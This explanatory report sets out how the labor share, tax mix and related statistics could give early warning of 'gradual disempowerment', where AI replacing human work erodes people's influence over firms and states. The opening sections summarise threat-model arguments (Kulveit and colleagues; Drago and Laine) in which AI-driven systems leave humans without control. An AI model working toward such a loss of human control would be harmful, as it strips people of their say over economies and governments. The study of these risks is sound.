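# Measuring the Erosion of Human Economic Leverage as an Early Warning of Disempowerment

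## What is human economic leverage, and how could AI erode it?

Human economic leverage is the influence people have over firms and governments because those institutions depend on their work, spending and taxes. Some researchers worry that artificial intelligence (AI) will reduce this dependence by doing the work more cheaply, and that people will then gradually lose influence over economies, states and culture, without any sudden takeover by machines. They call this gradual disempowerment. If it happens, it might show up in ordinary economic statistics before people have lost their influence. Candidates include the share of income paid for work, how easily firms can replace workers with machines, employment in the firms and occupations closest to AI, and the mix of taxes that funds governments.

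Nearly 1,000 members of the United Auto Workers used this leverage in June 2026, when they walked out of an axle plant in Three Rivers, Michigan, that makes parts for General Motors (GM) trucks. Pay for many of them had fallen in 2008 from as much as $29 an hour to $14.50, according to Carscoops' *UAW And Dauch Reach Tentative Agreement To End Strike Threatening GM Production* (2026), and the top rate had since recovered only to $22. About ten days into the strike, the union and the plant's owner, the Dauch Corporation, agreed on a top rate of $30 by 2030. The deal, which 80 percent approved, immediately raised the longest-serving workers' pay by $8 an hour, according to Briscoe's *American Axle UAW workers ratify new contract* (2026).

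The workers' leverage came from the money their absence could cost. Robinson (2026), in *UAW vs. Dauch vs. GM*, estimated that losing one day of full-size truck production at GM's plant in Flint would reduce the company's profits by at least $25 million. An extra $8 an hour for all 1,000 strikers would come to about $64,000 for an eight-hour day. Dauch would pay the raise while GM would lose the profit, but the gap between the two sums helps explain why a small group could bargain so forcefully. The strikers would have had much less leverage if Dauch could have made the axles without them.

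Workers at Hyundai appear to have drawn that conclusion in advance. Carscoops' *The AI Robots Won't Strike, So Hyundai's Workers Did It First* (2026) describes a three-day action in July 2026, in which the carmaker's South Korean employees left their shifts two hours early. Their union wanted higher pay, a share of annual profits, formal negotiations before humanoid robots arrive, and protection for workers' incomes as automation expands. Hyundai plans to bring such robots into its US factories from 2028, first for repetitive logistics work and by the end of the decade for more complex assembly. For now, roughly half of its cars still come from South Korea, and even a short stoppage there can cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A strike can still fail, however, and Hyundai's head of domestic production replied that past strikes had brought "nothing but irreversible production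 losses," lost wages and public criticism.

Governments depend on people in a similar way, and this dependence matters even when nobody stops working. When a state gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages and on what wage earners buy, rising unemployment reduces that revenue and increases spending on benefits. Such a state has a financial reason to keep its citizens healthy, trained and employed, whatever its leaders think of them. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "economic leverage" in much this sense. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that its implicit social contract may stop working if that need disappears.

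### From dependence to disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the worry as six linked claims. The first is that large social systems, such as economies and states, mostly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing inherent in them guarantees this.

The second claim explains why they do so. People have partial, explicit control over these systems through votes and purchases. Voters can remove a government, and a shop stocks what its customers buy. The systems also serve people because they cannot run without human labor and thought. An employer has to offer pay and conditions that someone will accept, and a state needs people to staff its offices and its army, any of whom might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues call this second kind of alignment implicit and think it is easy to underrate because no society has ever had to do without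 it.

If AI can substitute for people across most kinds of work, firms and states need people less, which weakens the implicit influence people have from being needed. Their explicit influence, through purchases and votes, then weakens too. Most people's purchases depend on their wages, so consumers who lose their jobs also have less say over what companies produce. People can keep the right to vote but have less influence over a government that relies on AI companies for revenue and AI systems for administration. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a company that keeps its human staff out of loyalty risks losing its market to one that does not, and competing states face a similar pressure.

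Kulveit and colleagues also argue that some existing incentives reward outcomes that are bad for people, and that AI systems could pursue those rewards more effectively than human employees do. Losses in one area can also cause losses in another. For example, a company can spend its profits on lobbying and win friendlier rules that increase those profits. Eventually, people could lose any meaningful ability to command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could become effectively irreversible, and they class it as an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent destruction of humanity's prospects.

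This argument is about mechanisms and does not rest on an experiment or a dated forecast. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in *Position*, a position paper, which is a format for defending a view. Several links in the argument can still be measured, especially the claim that firms and states are coming to need people less.

Drago and Laine (2025) similarly argue that AI able to replace most labor would put many governments and companies in the position of rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and so have little financial reason to invest in their citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* gives two reasons why powerful organizations look after ordinary people. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can affect whether those in charge keep their power. The essay applies the first reason to schools, arguing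 that even if parents still want human teachers, a state that no longer gains from an educated workforce loses its incentive to pay for them.

Both arguments begin with AI making governments and companies need people less, but they differ on who might end up in charge. Drago and Laine mostly worry that the people at the top of governments and companies would stay in charge and have less reason to care about everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues allow for an outcome in which no human group is in charge, not even the owners and officials who adopted the AI.

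### Reading a firm's accounts

Looking for that change in the statistics requires a few accounting terms. **Value added** is a firm's output minus the goods and services it buys from others. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value added in a country, with some adjustments for taxes and subsidies. The **labor share** is the part of value added that goes to workers as wages and benefits. The **capital share** is the part that goes to the owners of capital, which statisticians often calculate by subtracting labor income from value added.

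In this invented example, a bookkeeping firm starts to rent an AI system. The example gives amounts in thousands of dollars and leaves out taxes and depreciation.

| | Before AI | Just after renting AI | Some years later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sales | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,400 |
| Goods and services bought in | 400 | 460 | 1,100 |
| **Value added** | **600** | **540** | **1,300** |
| Wages and benefits | 390 | 270 | 455 |
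| Left for owners of capital | 210 | 270 | 845 |
| **Labor share** | **65%** | **50%** | **35%** |
| **Capital share** | **35%** | **50%** | **65%** |

In the second column, the firm pays $60,000 for the AI service and cuts its wage bill by $120,000. The rental fee counts as a purchased service, so value added falls to $540,000 and the labor share to 50 percent. If the firm had bought its own system, the purchase would count as investment, value added would stay at $600,000, and the same wage cut would lower the labor share to 45 percent. Two firms that automate the same work can therefore report different labor shares because one rents its AI and the other buys it.

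The same difficulty arises for whole economies. Kulveit and colleagues describe the labor share as remarkably stable at about 60 percent of GDP. But Bureau of Labor Statistics data in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) show that the US labor share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, before the recent spread of AI.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The firm in the last column of the table has grown and pays its workers more in total than it did before it used AI, yet they receive a much smaller share of what it earns. Kulveit and colleagues draw a similar distinction for humanity as a whole. In *relative* disempowerment, people lose their role in steering the economy, though they may be richer than before. In *absolute* disempowerment, they become materially worse off, and in the extreme case they can no longer obtain what they need to live because AI-run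 activities outbid them for land, energy and other resources.

Relative disempowerment is the harder of the two to notice. GDP, average income and household consumption are all measures of level, and all of them can rise while human influence declines. A simple identity shows how this works for wages:

average pay per worker = labor share × value added per worker

If value added per worker grows by half while the labor share drops from 60 to 45 percent, average pay still rises by 12.5 percent. *Resolving the automation paradox* models a competitive economy in which doubling both labor and capital doubles output, and estimates that further automation in the United States would raise average wages while lowering the labor share. It adds that wages could still fall in some sectors and that inequality may grow. If the estimate is right, several years of rising average pay would not be evidence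 against relative disempowerment.

Growth could also weaken the political response. People tend to protest when they are losing jobs and savings, and they can point to the damage. When their incomes are rising, they have less reason to ask whether anyone still depends on them, and by the time their position worsens in absolute terms, they may have few means left to defend it. This is why Kulveit and colleagues do not take prosperity as reassurance, and why a useful indicator has to track dependence on people as well as living standards.

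### Four channels of leverage

People can influence firms and governments economically through at least four channels. Each channel has its own candidate indicators, some of which measure it much more accurately than others.

| Channel | How it gives people influence | Indicator meant to track it |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding work | Output stops, or falls, when people strike, quit or refuse a task | Labor share; ease of replacing labor with capital; employment in frontier firms and AI-exposed occupations |
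| Spending | Firms compete for customers, who can boycott them or buy elsewhere | No direct one among the main candidates; the labor share serves as a rough guide |
| Paying taxes | Governments gain when citizens earn and spend more | Composition of the tax base |
| Owning assets | Owners vote on company decisions and receive income without working | Capital share, together with data on who owns the capital |

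The work channel has the most indicators because it has several parts. The labor share measures what firms pay for work, but not how easily they could manage without it. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage change in firms' ratio of capital to labor when the relative price of the two changes by one percent. Employment figures could show where the need for people shrinks first, whether in frontier firms, which lead in developing or using AI, or in AI-exposed occupations, where current systems can do or speed up many of the tasks.

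People can also lose their leverage while keeping their pay. Amodei suggests that rich companies might one day keep paying employees who have long since stopped providing economic value in the traditional sense. If statisticians still counted this pay as wages, it would prop up the labor share, even though the employees could no longer threaten to withhold anything the company needed.

Spending is the channel that current measures cover least well. Most households live mainly on wages, so a falling labor share suggests that their purchasing power is shrinking relative to the economy, but it gives little indication of whom firms are producing for. Drago and Laine think much of the economy could eventually run without human consumers, with companies selling energy, computing power and machines to each other and to states. Total sales could then look strong even as households' share of them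 shrank.

Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse is taking hold if rich countries' budgets came to look more like Saudi Arabia's, with AI companies in the place of oil. Their essay says Saudi Arabia draws 75 percent of state revenue from oil. By contrast, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in 2022 in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

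Assets work differently from the other three channels. When wages fall relative to total income, workers' spending and tax payments tend to weaken too, but owners of shares may gain. The Hyundai union's demand for a share of profits can be read as an attempt to turn leverage that comes from work into a claim that might outlast it. The capital share alone doesn't measure how widespread such claims are, since it has the same value whether a handful of people own the machines or everyone does. Broad ownership is also the basis of a major objection to the whole argument, that people could keep their influence as owners after losing it as workers.

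### The metrics that Kulveit and colleagues propose

Kulveit and colleagues treat the labor share as a starting point and call for measures specific to AI. The main one is an "AI share of GDP", separate from the labor and capital shares. They also suggest tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money these systems spend without human supervision, and how wealth shifts between industries that rely heavily on AI and those that rely on people.

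An AI share of GDP is hard to define because the national accounts assign the income from AI systems to their owners, within the capital share of whichever company sells or uses the system. In the bookkeeping example, counting AI companies' sales would give $60,000, while counting the wages AI had replaced would give $120,000. Competition among AI companies could widen the gap, because a lower rental fee would shrink the first number even as the system took over more of the work.

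The available data are even coarser. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), which traces AI investment and production through the components of US GDP, notes that official statistics often capture only a broad "technology" sector. It also finds that the investment boom has added less to US GDP than the headline figures suggest, because much of the hardware is imported. Even an accurate measure of the AI sector's size would show little about who controls it, which may be why the proposed metrics include decisions and spending as well as income.

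Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of measurement is undeveloped. For many of the systems that concern them, researchers have no outside reference point for judging how well the system serves people. No past economy has run without human labor, so there is no record of how the labor share or the tax base changes as an economy approaches that state. Kulveit and colleagues call for research into **early-warning indicators**, which here means statistics that change before people lose their influence, reliably enough to be believed and early enough for people to act. If the labor share fell only after strikes had stopped working, it would record the loss accurately but too late to serve as a warning.

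## How is the labor share calculated, and where does it stand?

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the most widely quoted measure of the labor share, and the latest reading is the lowest since the series began in 1947. In the third quarter of 2026, workers at the businesses the measure covers received 52.7 percent of the value those businesses produced, according to the BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The share hovered around 63 percent through the late 20th century, as economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York write in *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics.

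### What the official US series covers

BLS divides the compensation workers earn in a quarter by the value of output in that quarter, both in current dollars. Compensation includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn for their own work, and output is the sector's value added.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' headline series covers only the nonfarm business sector, which is about three-quarters of the economy. It leaves out government, the armed forces, nonprofit institutions, private households and farms. It also leaves out the rental value of owner-occupied homes, which GDP includes as if the owners paid rent to themselves.

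These omissions affect the figure in different directions. Adding government and nonprofits, which make up roughly 15 percent of the economy, would raise the labor share, according to DiSalvo and York in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, an analysis for the Tax Foundation, a US think tank. This is because the national accounts assume that government makes no net profit, so its value added consists entirely of staff pay and depreciation, as Karabarbounis (2023) explains in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*. Adding housing would lower the labor share, because a house generates rent but almost no wages. Farms matter little today, but farm owners' income was 6 percent of the total in the late 1940s, so comparisons with the start of the series are less reliable.

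The BLS figure excludes government workers, which is its most important gap as a measure of human economic leverage. A government could replace many of its officials and soldiers with AI without changing the figure.

The ratio also draws on two different ways of measuring the economy. GDP adds up what buyers spend on final goods and services, while gross domestic income (GDI) adds up what everyone earns from producing them. The two should be equal, but they come from different data and rarely agree exactly. DiSalvo and York point out that BLS takes compensation from the income side and output from the product side. A change in the gap between GDP and GDI can therefore move the labor share even if employers are paying out the same proportion of what they earn.

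### Pay, prices and productivity

Total pay is hourly pay multiplied by hours worked, and the value of output is its price multiplied by its quantity. Dividing one by the other gives

labor share = (hourly pay ÷ output price) ÷ output per hour

Output per hour is labor productivity. For small changes, this becomes a simple subtraction:

% change in labor share ≈ % change in hourly pay − % change in output prices − % change in productivity

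Suppose that workers in a sector put in 1,000 hours at $30 an hour and produce output worth $50,000. Their pay comes to $30,000, so the labor share is 60 percent. Over the next year, hourly pay rises by 4 percent, output prices by 2 percent and productivity by 3 percent, while hours stay the same. Subtracting price and productivity growth from pay growth gives 4 − 2 − 3 = −1 percent, so the labor share should fall by about 1 percent of its value, or 0.6 percentage points, to about 59.4 percent. Calculating the share directly gives the same result, since pay is now $31,200 and output is worth $52,530. The share falls because productivity grew faster than pay adjusted for output prices.

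The formula must use the prices of the sector's own output. Articles about pay usually adjust for consumer prices instead, to show what a paycheck can buy, but doing that here gives the wrong labor share. If consumer prices in the example rose by 4 percent, pay would not have grown at all in terms of what workers can buy, and subtracting productivity growth would suggest that the labor share had fallen by 3 percent, to 58.2 percent. The true figure would still be 59.4 percent, because the sector's wage bill and the value of its output would be the same. The workers would have lost buying power to landlords or to sellers of fuel or imported goods, and not necessarily to the owners of the firms they work for.

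In the third quarter of 2026, for example, hourly compensation grew at an annual rate of 2.8 percent and productivity at 4.9 percent, its fastest rate since the third quarter of 2020. Prices for the whole economy can approximate output prices in the nonfarm business sector. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), GDP grew by 6.2 percent in current dollars and 4.3 percent after inflation, which implies that prices rose by about 1.8 percent. The formula then gives a change in the labor share of 2.8 − 1.8 − 4.9 = −3.9 percent at an annual rate, or about −1 percent within the quarter.

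The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, also reported that consumer prices rose by 2.1 percent. Using that figure would change the estimate only slightly, to −4.2 percent. The BEA's index for everything US residents buy, including imports and investment goods, rose by 2.7 percent. Using that index would give an apparent decline of 4.8 percent, almost a full point of which would come from choosing the wrong prices.

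The pay in the formula is also an average, and both a bank executive's bonus and a cleaner's wages count as labor income. The economist Jared Bernstein, who gives the same formula in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* (econjared), notes that the labor share could rise because the highest earners were doing better while low earners fell behind.

### The readings since 1947

Economists once treated the labor share as close to a constant. Karabarbounis recalls that in 1939 John Maynard Keynes called its stability in Britain and the United States "a bit of a miracle," and that in 1958 Robert Solow suspected this stability might be an illusion.

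The US record looked fairly stable for about another forty years. The labor share was 65.8 percent in early 1947 and 62.8 percent at the end of 2000, according to a table the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in 2017. It then dropped below 60 percent in 2005 and reached 56.0 percent in late 2011. The share peaked at 66.2 percent in the last quarter of 1960, according to the data charted in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026).

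The labor share recovered after its 2011 low, reaching 58.4 percent in the third quarter of 2016, so that low did not begin an unbroken decline. Phillips's chart puts the share mostly between 54 and 57 percent from 2010 on, so later revisions appear to have erased part of the recovery.

The labor share has fallen quickly in recent quarters. It was 55.3 percent in early 2025 (Scheid, 2026) and 53.8 percent by the third quarter, a record low at the time (Fortune, 2026). It was 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then reported another record low in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, and the share fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter.

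GDP is about $33 trillion, and the nonfarm business sector accounts for three-quarters of it, so one percentage point of the labor share is worth roughly $250 billion a year. At today's level of output, the drop from 63 percent to 52.7 percent comes to around $2.5 trillion a year.

Single quarters are a poor guide to the trend. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* data as of March 2026, the share rose at an annual rate of 3.9 percent in the first quarter of 2025, then fell at annual rates of 4.6 and 5.6 percent in the next two. The share also moves with the business cycle. Liberty Street Economics found that before 2000, it typically rose during a recession, fell as the economy recovered and rose again later in the expansion.

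Revisions can be as large as the changes that make headlines. BLS first put the labor share for early 2026 at 54.1 percent, according to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website Indeed. About a month later the figure was 53.7 percent, according to Quartz (2026). The second-quarter figure changed less, from the 52.9 percent reported by GDN Online to 52.8 percent. BLS raised its estimate of third-quarter productivity growth from 3.6 percent in the preliminary release to 4.9 percent in the December revision.

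This is also why subtracting one published reading from the next can mislead. The change from 52.8 to 52.7 percent looks negligible, but the formula implies that the share fell by about half a percentage point in the third quarter. That would put the second-quarter share at about 53.2 percent, so BLS has probably revised it upward since announcing 52.8. November's preliminary figures for the BLS *Business Sector* series, which adds farms, also showed the share falling in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 2.9 percent, even before BLS revised productivity upward. A warning system built on this indicator would need to compare quarters within a single release and wait for several quarters of data.

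### Other ways to measure it

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes more than one labor share. The 67.8 percent for 1987 in *Resolving the automation paradox* matches the annual BLS series for the *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*. The quarterly series was about 63 percent that year. Comparing the annual figure for 1987 with a later quarterly figure would overstate the decline in the labor share by about five points.

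The simplest alternative is to divide all employee compensation by GDI. This measure includes government, nonprofits and farms, and takes both numbers from the income side of the accounts. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports a share of 49.6 percent for the third quarter of 2026 and says the country is on track for its first year below half since records began in 1929. The claim about the first year is slightly off, because the share in 1929 was 49.5 percent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*. In the same table, the share rises to 58.4 percent in 1970 and then begins to decline. The latest readings in the BLS series look unprecedented partly because the series starts too late to include the 1929 low.

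With a labor share of 49.6 percent, the other half contains the income of capital owners, but also depreciation, sales taxes and tariffs, and all the income of the self-employed, including the part that is pay for their work.

Karabarbounis prefers a measure that covers the whole economy but leaves out income that is hard to classify, removing taxes on production and the income of the self-employed from the total before dividing. This method gives a labor share of about 62 percent using Karabarbounis's figures for 2019, and about 58 percent using DiSalvo and York's breakdown of GDI for the second quarter of 2026. The level is much higher than in the other two series, but the share falls in all three.

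The other version Karabarbounis favors covers only corporations. Their accounts separate wages from profits, so nobody has to guess how to split an owner's income, as they would for unincorporated businesses. The drawback is that this version leaves out part of the economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes quarterly figures for nonfinancial corporations, says they accounted for about 51 percent of GDP in 2024.

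| Measure | What it covers | Latest reading | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS headline series | Nonfarm business, about three-quarters of the economy | 52.7% (Q3 2026) | About 63% in the late 20th century; falling since the early 2000s |
| Compensation over GDI | Whole economy | 49.6% (Q3 2026) | 49.5% in 1929, 58.4% in 1970, 56.6% in 2000, 50.9% in 2025 |
| Karabarbounis's whole-economy measure | Whole economy, minus production taxes and self-employed income | About 58% (Q2 2026, calculated from DiSalvo and York) | About 62% in 2019; down roughly 7 points from World War II to 2022 |
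| Nonfinancial corporations | About half of GDP | Labor cost per unit of output down 0.8% in the year to Q3 2026 | Labor share down 0.7% in the year to Q3 2025 |

The corporate row shows labor cost per unit of output, which equals the labor share multiplied by the output price. If corporations raised their prices at all during the year, their labor share therefore fell by more than 0.8 percent. Their profit per unit rose by 18.7 percent in the same period, which is consistent with such a fall.

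All four measures have declined recently. They differ on how low the share is now compared with the past, and the difference depends heavily on the starting date and on what each measure counts as income.

### Outside the United States

The labor share has also fallen outside the United States. Karabarbounis estimates that the global share has dropped by about 6 percentage points since 1980, with declines in most countries of Europe and Asia and in emerging markets. Some countries' shares may still have held steady or risen.

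The level of the labor share is harder to compare across countries than its trend. The international accounting standard has no separate line for the income of self-employed people. The nearest substitute is the surplus of private unincorporated businesses, but some of these businesses pay their owners wages, and some self-employed people are legally incorporated. A country with many small farms and family shops can appear to have a very low labor share because few people there are on a payroll. Countries also differ in how much of their economy is farming, housing or government, which have different typical labor shares.

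For international comparisons, Karabarbounis therefore recommends the corporate labor share, which covers a fairly similar mix of activities across countries. Even by this measure, the labor share began declining around 1980, and the decline had reached most regions by the early 2020s. This makes any effect of AI hard to detect, because a further fall of a percentage point or two could be a continuation of the existing trend.

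## Which income counts as pay for work?

The labor share is hard to measure when the worker and the owner are the same person. For example, a consultant who works alone bills clients $200,000 in a year and spends $20,000 of it on travel, software and other purchases. The remaining $180,000 is value added, but it is unclear how much of it is a wage for 2,000 hours of work and how much is profit on the business. The economist Justin Wolfers uses a firm like this to explain the problem in Platypus Economics' *No, the K-shaped economy isn't over*.

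If the consultant has not set up a corporation, the national accounts record all $180,000 as proprietors' income, the income of unincorporated business owners. Proprietors' income made up 6.7% of US gross domestic income in the second quarter of 2026, according to DiSalvo and York, so the choice of how to split it between labor and capital can move the labor share by several percentage points.

### Ways to split an owner's income

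The economist Douglas Gollin set out three adjustments in *Getting Income Shares Right* (2002). The first counts all proprietors' income as pay for work. The second assumes that labor earns the same share of income in owners' businesses as in the rest of the economy. The third assumes that owners earn the average pay of employees. BLS uses an hourly version of the third.

Some researchers choose a fixed split instead. In *Distributional National Accounts* (2018), Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman count 70 percent of proprietors' income as pay for work. Another approach assumes that proprietors' buildings and equipment earn the same rate of return as those of corporations, and counts the rest of the proprietors' income as pay.

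To see how much the choice matters, imagine an economy with value added of $1,000 billion and no taxes on production. Employees work 14 billion hours at $40 an hour, for a total of $560 billion. Another $320 billion clearly belongs to capital, and the remaining $120 billion is proprietors' income. Proprietors work 1.4 billion hours and have business assets worth $300 billion. Corporations earn a 10 percent return on their assets. The consultant lives in this economy and owns $50,000 of equipment.

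| How to treat owners' income | Consultant's pay for work | All owners' pay for work | Labor share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All of it is capital income | $0 | $0 | 56.0% |
| Owners earn employees' hourly pay (BLS) | $80,000 | $56 billion | 61.6% |
| Same labor share as the rest of the economy | $114,500 | $76 billion | 63.6% |
| Fixed split, 70 percent labor | $126,000 | $84 billion | 64.4% |
| Owners' assets earn the corporate return | $175,000 | $90 billion | 65.0% |
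| All of it is pay for work | $180,000 | $120 billion | 68.0% |

Employees receive $560 billion of the $880 billion that is easy to classify, or 63.6 percent, so the third row counts the same percentage of owners' income as pay. The fifth row subtracts a 10 percent return on $300 billion of assets, or $30 billion, from owners' income and counts the remaining $90 billion as pay.

Karabarbounis considers the first row the least satisfactory because it treats owners as if they did no work. He prefers the third row to the BLS method because he sees no reason why unincorporated businesses should need a different mix of labor and capital from incorporated ones. He also cites evidence that people value being their own boss. If owners earned as much per hour as employees and also enjoyed their independence, they would be better off than employees, which he finds implausible.

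The third row, however, treats a consultant with a laptop as if the business relied on capital as heavily as the average firm, an average that includes factories and oil wells. A method based on the business's own assets suits the consultant better, but it requires data on capital income that are available only once a year and after a long delay. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the U.S. labor share*, this is why the quarterly series uses hourly pay.

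### How the official method exaggerated the decline

Because BLS gives owners the same hourly pay as employees, its labor share depends on only two ratios:

labor share = (employees' pay ÷ value added) × (1 + owners' hours ÷ employees' hours)

In the invented economy this is 56 percent × 1.1, or 61.6 percent. The estimate of owners' pay doesn't depend on what they actually earn. If a bad year cut proprietors' income from $120 billion to $50 billion while everyone's hours stayed the same, BLS would still credit owners with $56 billion of pay, and their capital would appear to have lost $6 billion.

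The US Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges that its method implied a negative return on owners' capital in 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987 and in two quarters of 1991. The measured labor share was therefore probably too high in the 1980s, which made the later decline look steeper than it was.

*The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) compares the average labor share for 1948 to 1987 with the average for 2010 to 2012. The published BLS series fell by 6.4 percentage points between the two periods. The decline was 4.7 points if owners' income was assumed to have the same labor share as the rest of the economy, and 3.6 points if owners' pay was estimated using the return on their assets. The paper concludes that about a third of the published decline came from the way BLS estimates owners' pay.

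Their figures also show how this happened. Proprietors' income fell only slightly between the two periods, from 9.0 to 8.4 percent of the sector's income. But owners worked a shrinking share of all hours, so the pay that BLS credited to them fell more, from about 7.5 to 5.0 percent. BLS counted the rest of their income, a growing share, as a return on their capital.

Most of the decline remained after this correction. Employees' pay alone, which can be measured without any guess about owners, fell from 57.1 to 53.3 percent of the sector's income.

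DiSalvo and York estimate that the part of proprietors' income that BLS in effect assigns to capital rose from less than a fifth in 1990 to about half in 2026. If proprietors' income is still about 8.4 percent of the sector's income, moving 30 percent of proprietors' income from labor to capital would lower the labor share by 2.5 percentage points, roughly a quarter of its fall from 63 percent to 52.7 percent.

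Whether those 2.5 points are a mistake depends on why owners now earn so much more per hour than employees. Owners may have more capital, or their own work may have become more valuable. DiSalvo and York favor the second explanation, citing research that finds proprietors' income to be mostly pay for work. Much of that research comes from economists who study how owners respond to taxes.

### How owners turned wages into profit

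The corporate labor share does not fully avoid the problem, because people who both own and run a corporation can often choose whether to pay themselves in wages or in profit, and the choice can affect their US taxes.

An ordinary US company, or C corporation, pays corporate income tax on its profit, and its shareholders pay tax again on their dividends. An S corporation is a pass-through business, meaning its profit is taxed only as its owners' personal income. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) gives the top federal rates for 2017. Those rates imply the following tax on an extra $100 for a high-earning owner who also manages the firm.

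| Type of firm | Tax if the owner takes $100 as profit | Tax if the owner takes $100 as wages |
|---|---:|---:|
| C corporation | $50.47 | $43.40 |
| S corporation | $39.60 | $43.40 |

The owner of a C corporation saves about $7 by calling the money wages, while the owner of an S corporation saves almost $4 by calling it profit. Owners pay the least tax by organizing as an S corporation and taking the money as profit. The law requires these owners to pay themselves a "reasonable" wage, but the tax authorities rarely challenge what they report.

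This incentive dates from the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which cut the top personal income tax rate below the corporate rate, according to The Economist's *American capitalism is run by millionaires, not billionaires*. Many private companies reorganized as pass-throughs. State laws later protected partners from personal liability for their business's debts, which made partnerships more attractive to large law firms, consultancies and investment funds.

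Smith and colleagues used tax records to measure how much pay this had hidden. They followed 183,000 firms that switched from C to S corporation between 2000 and 2012, and compared each firm's wage bill, as a percentage of its sales, before and after the switch. In the year of the switch, the wage bill fell by an average of 2.29 percent of sales and reported profit rose by a corresponding amount. They interpret the drop as pay relabeled as profit, because a firm replacing workers with machines would be unlikely to cut its wage bill so abruptly in the same year it changed its tax status.

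The drop was largest in small firms, at 3.25 percent of sales for those with annual sales between $100,000 and $500,000. Firms with sales above $100 million showed no clear change. After weighting firms by size, Smith and colleagues estimated that relabeled wages were 1.22 percent of all S corporation sales. Those sales were $8.12 trillion in 2017, which implies that about $99 billion of pay was recorded as profit.

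Partnerships required a different calculation because they lie outside the corporate sector and pay their partners mostly in profits. Smith and colleagues added the growth of partnerships beyond their 1986 share of GDP back to the corporate sector. They then assumed partners would have taken the same share of their income in wages as owners of similarly sized S corporations.

With both corrections, the corporate labor share fell from 62.9 percent in 1978 to 59.5 percent in 2017, a drop of 3.4 points. The official 2017 figure is 57.9 percent, a drop of 5.0 points. Relabeling and reorganization therefore explain about a third of the official decline, or between a quarter and two fifths under other assumptions.

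Firms that switch may be the ones with the most to gain from relabeling, in which case the estimate is too high. But they may also have been more cautious than firms that were pass-throughs from the start, because the tax authorities could easily compare a switching firm's new returns with its old ones.

More than half of the correction comes from skilled services such as law, consulting, medicine and finance. The number of law firms organized as S corporations rose from 25,000 in 1994 to 113,000 in 2016, while the number organized as C corporations fell. Income that had once appeared as lawyers' wages now appeared as profit, but that is little reason to think the firms needed their lawyers less.

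Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who co-wrote the study, updated it in 2026. The drop in the corporate labor share since 2000 had become sharper, but they still attribute about a third of it to these tax responses, econjared reports. Most of the missing labor income is still in professional services, finance and health care.

These results give only partial support to the claim that proprietors' income is mostly pay for work. Smith and colleagues estimate that under different tax rules, partners would have reported 41.9 percent of their income as wages in 2014, which is close to the even split that BLS now implies. The share had fallen from 55.9 percent in 2001 because larger firms had become partnerships. But they note that a broader definition of pay for work, which includes the value of an owner's skills and past effort, gives a higher figure. Their earlier research on firms whose owners died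 or retired supports the broader definition.

### Pay in shares

Large companies also pay employees in shares, or in options to buy shares at a fixed price, and wage statistics can miss this pay. Suppose an engineer receives options on 1,000 shares at $10 each and uses them when the shares are worth $100. The gain is $90,000, and whether any of it counts as pay depends on the type of option, as Zwick (2022) explains in *Comments on "Human Capitalists"*. With an ordinary option, the employer reports the $90,000 as wages. With an "incentive" option, which has tax advantages, the gain is treated only as a capital gain and does not appear in the labor share. A third type of award, the restricted stock unit, is a promise of shares at a later date, and the employer reports their value as wages when the employee receives them.

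In *Human Capitalists*, Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan (2021) estimated how much pay goes uncounted in US manufacturing. They used the shares that companies set aside for staff, rather than the gains that employees report to the tax authorities. When PayPal went public, for example, it had 60.5 million shares outstanding and had reserved another 11.0 million for present and future awards.

Shares and options made up 36 percent of high-skilled employees' pay in the 2010s, according to research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Capital Gains Can Be Labor Income* (2026). In 2019 this equity pay equaled 7 percent of value added in manufacturing. Counting it as labor income reduces the decline in manufacturing's labor share since the 1980s by 32 percent. High-skilled workers' share of value added fell from 17 to 11 percent if equity pay is excluded, but hardly fell if it is included.

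The rest of the decline therefore fell almost entirely on other workers. When pay in company shares is included, high-skilled employees' portion of all labor income in manufacturing rose from about a third in the early 1960s to two thirds in the 2010s.

Zwick tested whether shares could plausibly account for a third of the decline in the whole corporate sector. He assumed that employees own 10 percent of corporate equity and are therefore entitled to about 10 percent of profits. That is within the 7 to 11 percent of profits needed to explain a third of the decline, but below the 20 to 34 percent needed to explain all of it. This makes the estimate credible but doesn't confirm it, because the 10 percent is an assumption. Separately, *Equity Pay Beyond the C-Suite* (Eisfeldt, Falato and colleagues, 2024) estimates that firms have in effect promised employees about 11 percent of the firms' market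 value.

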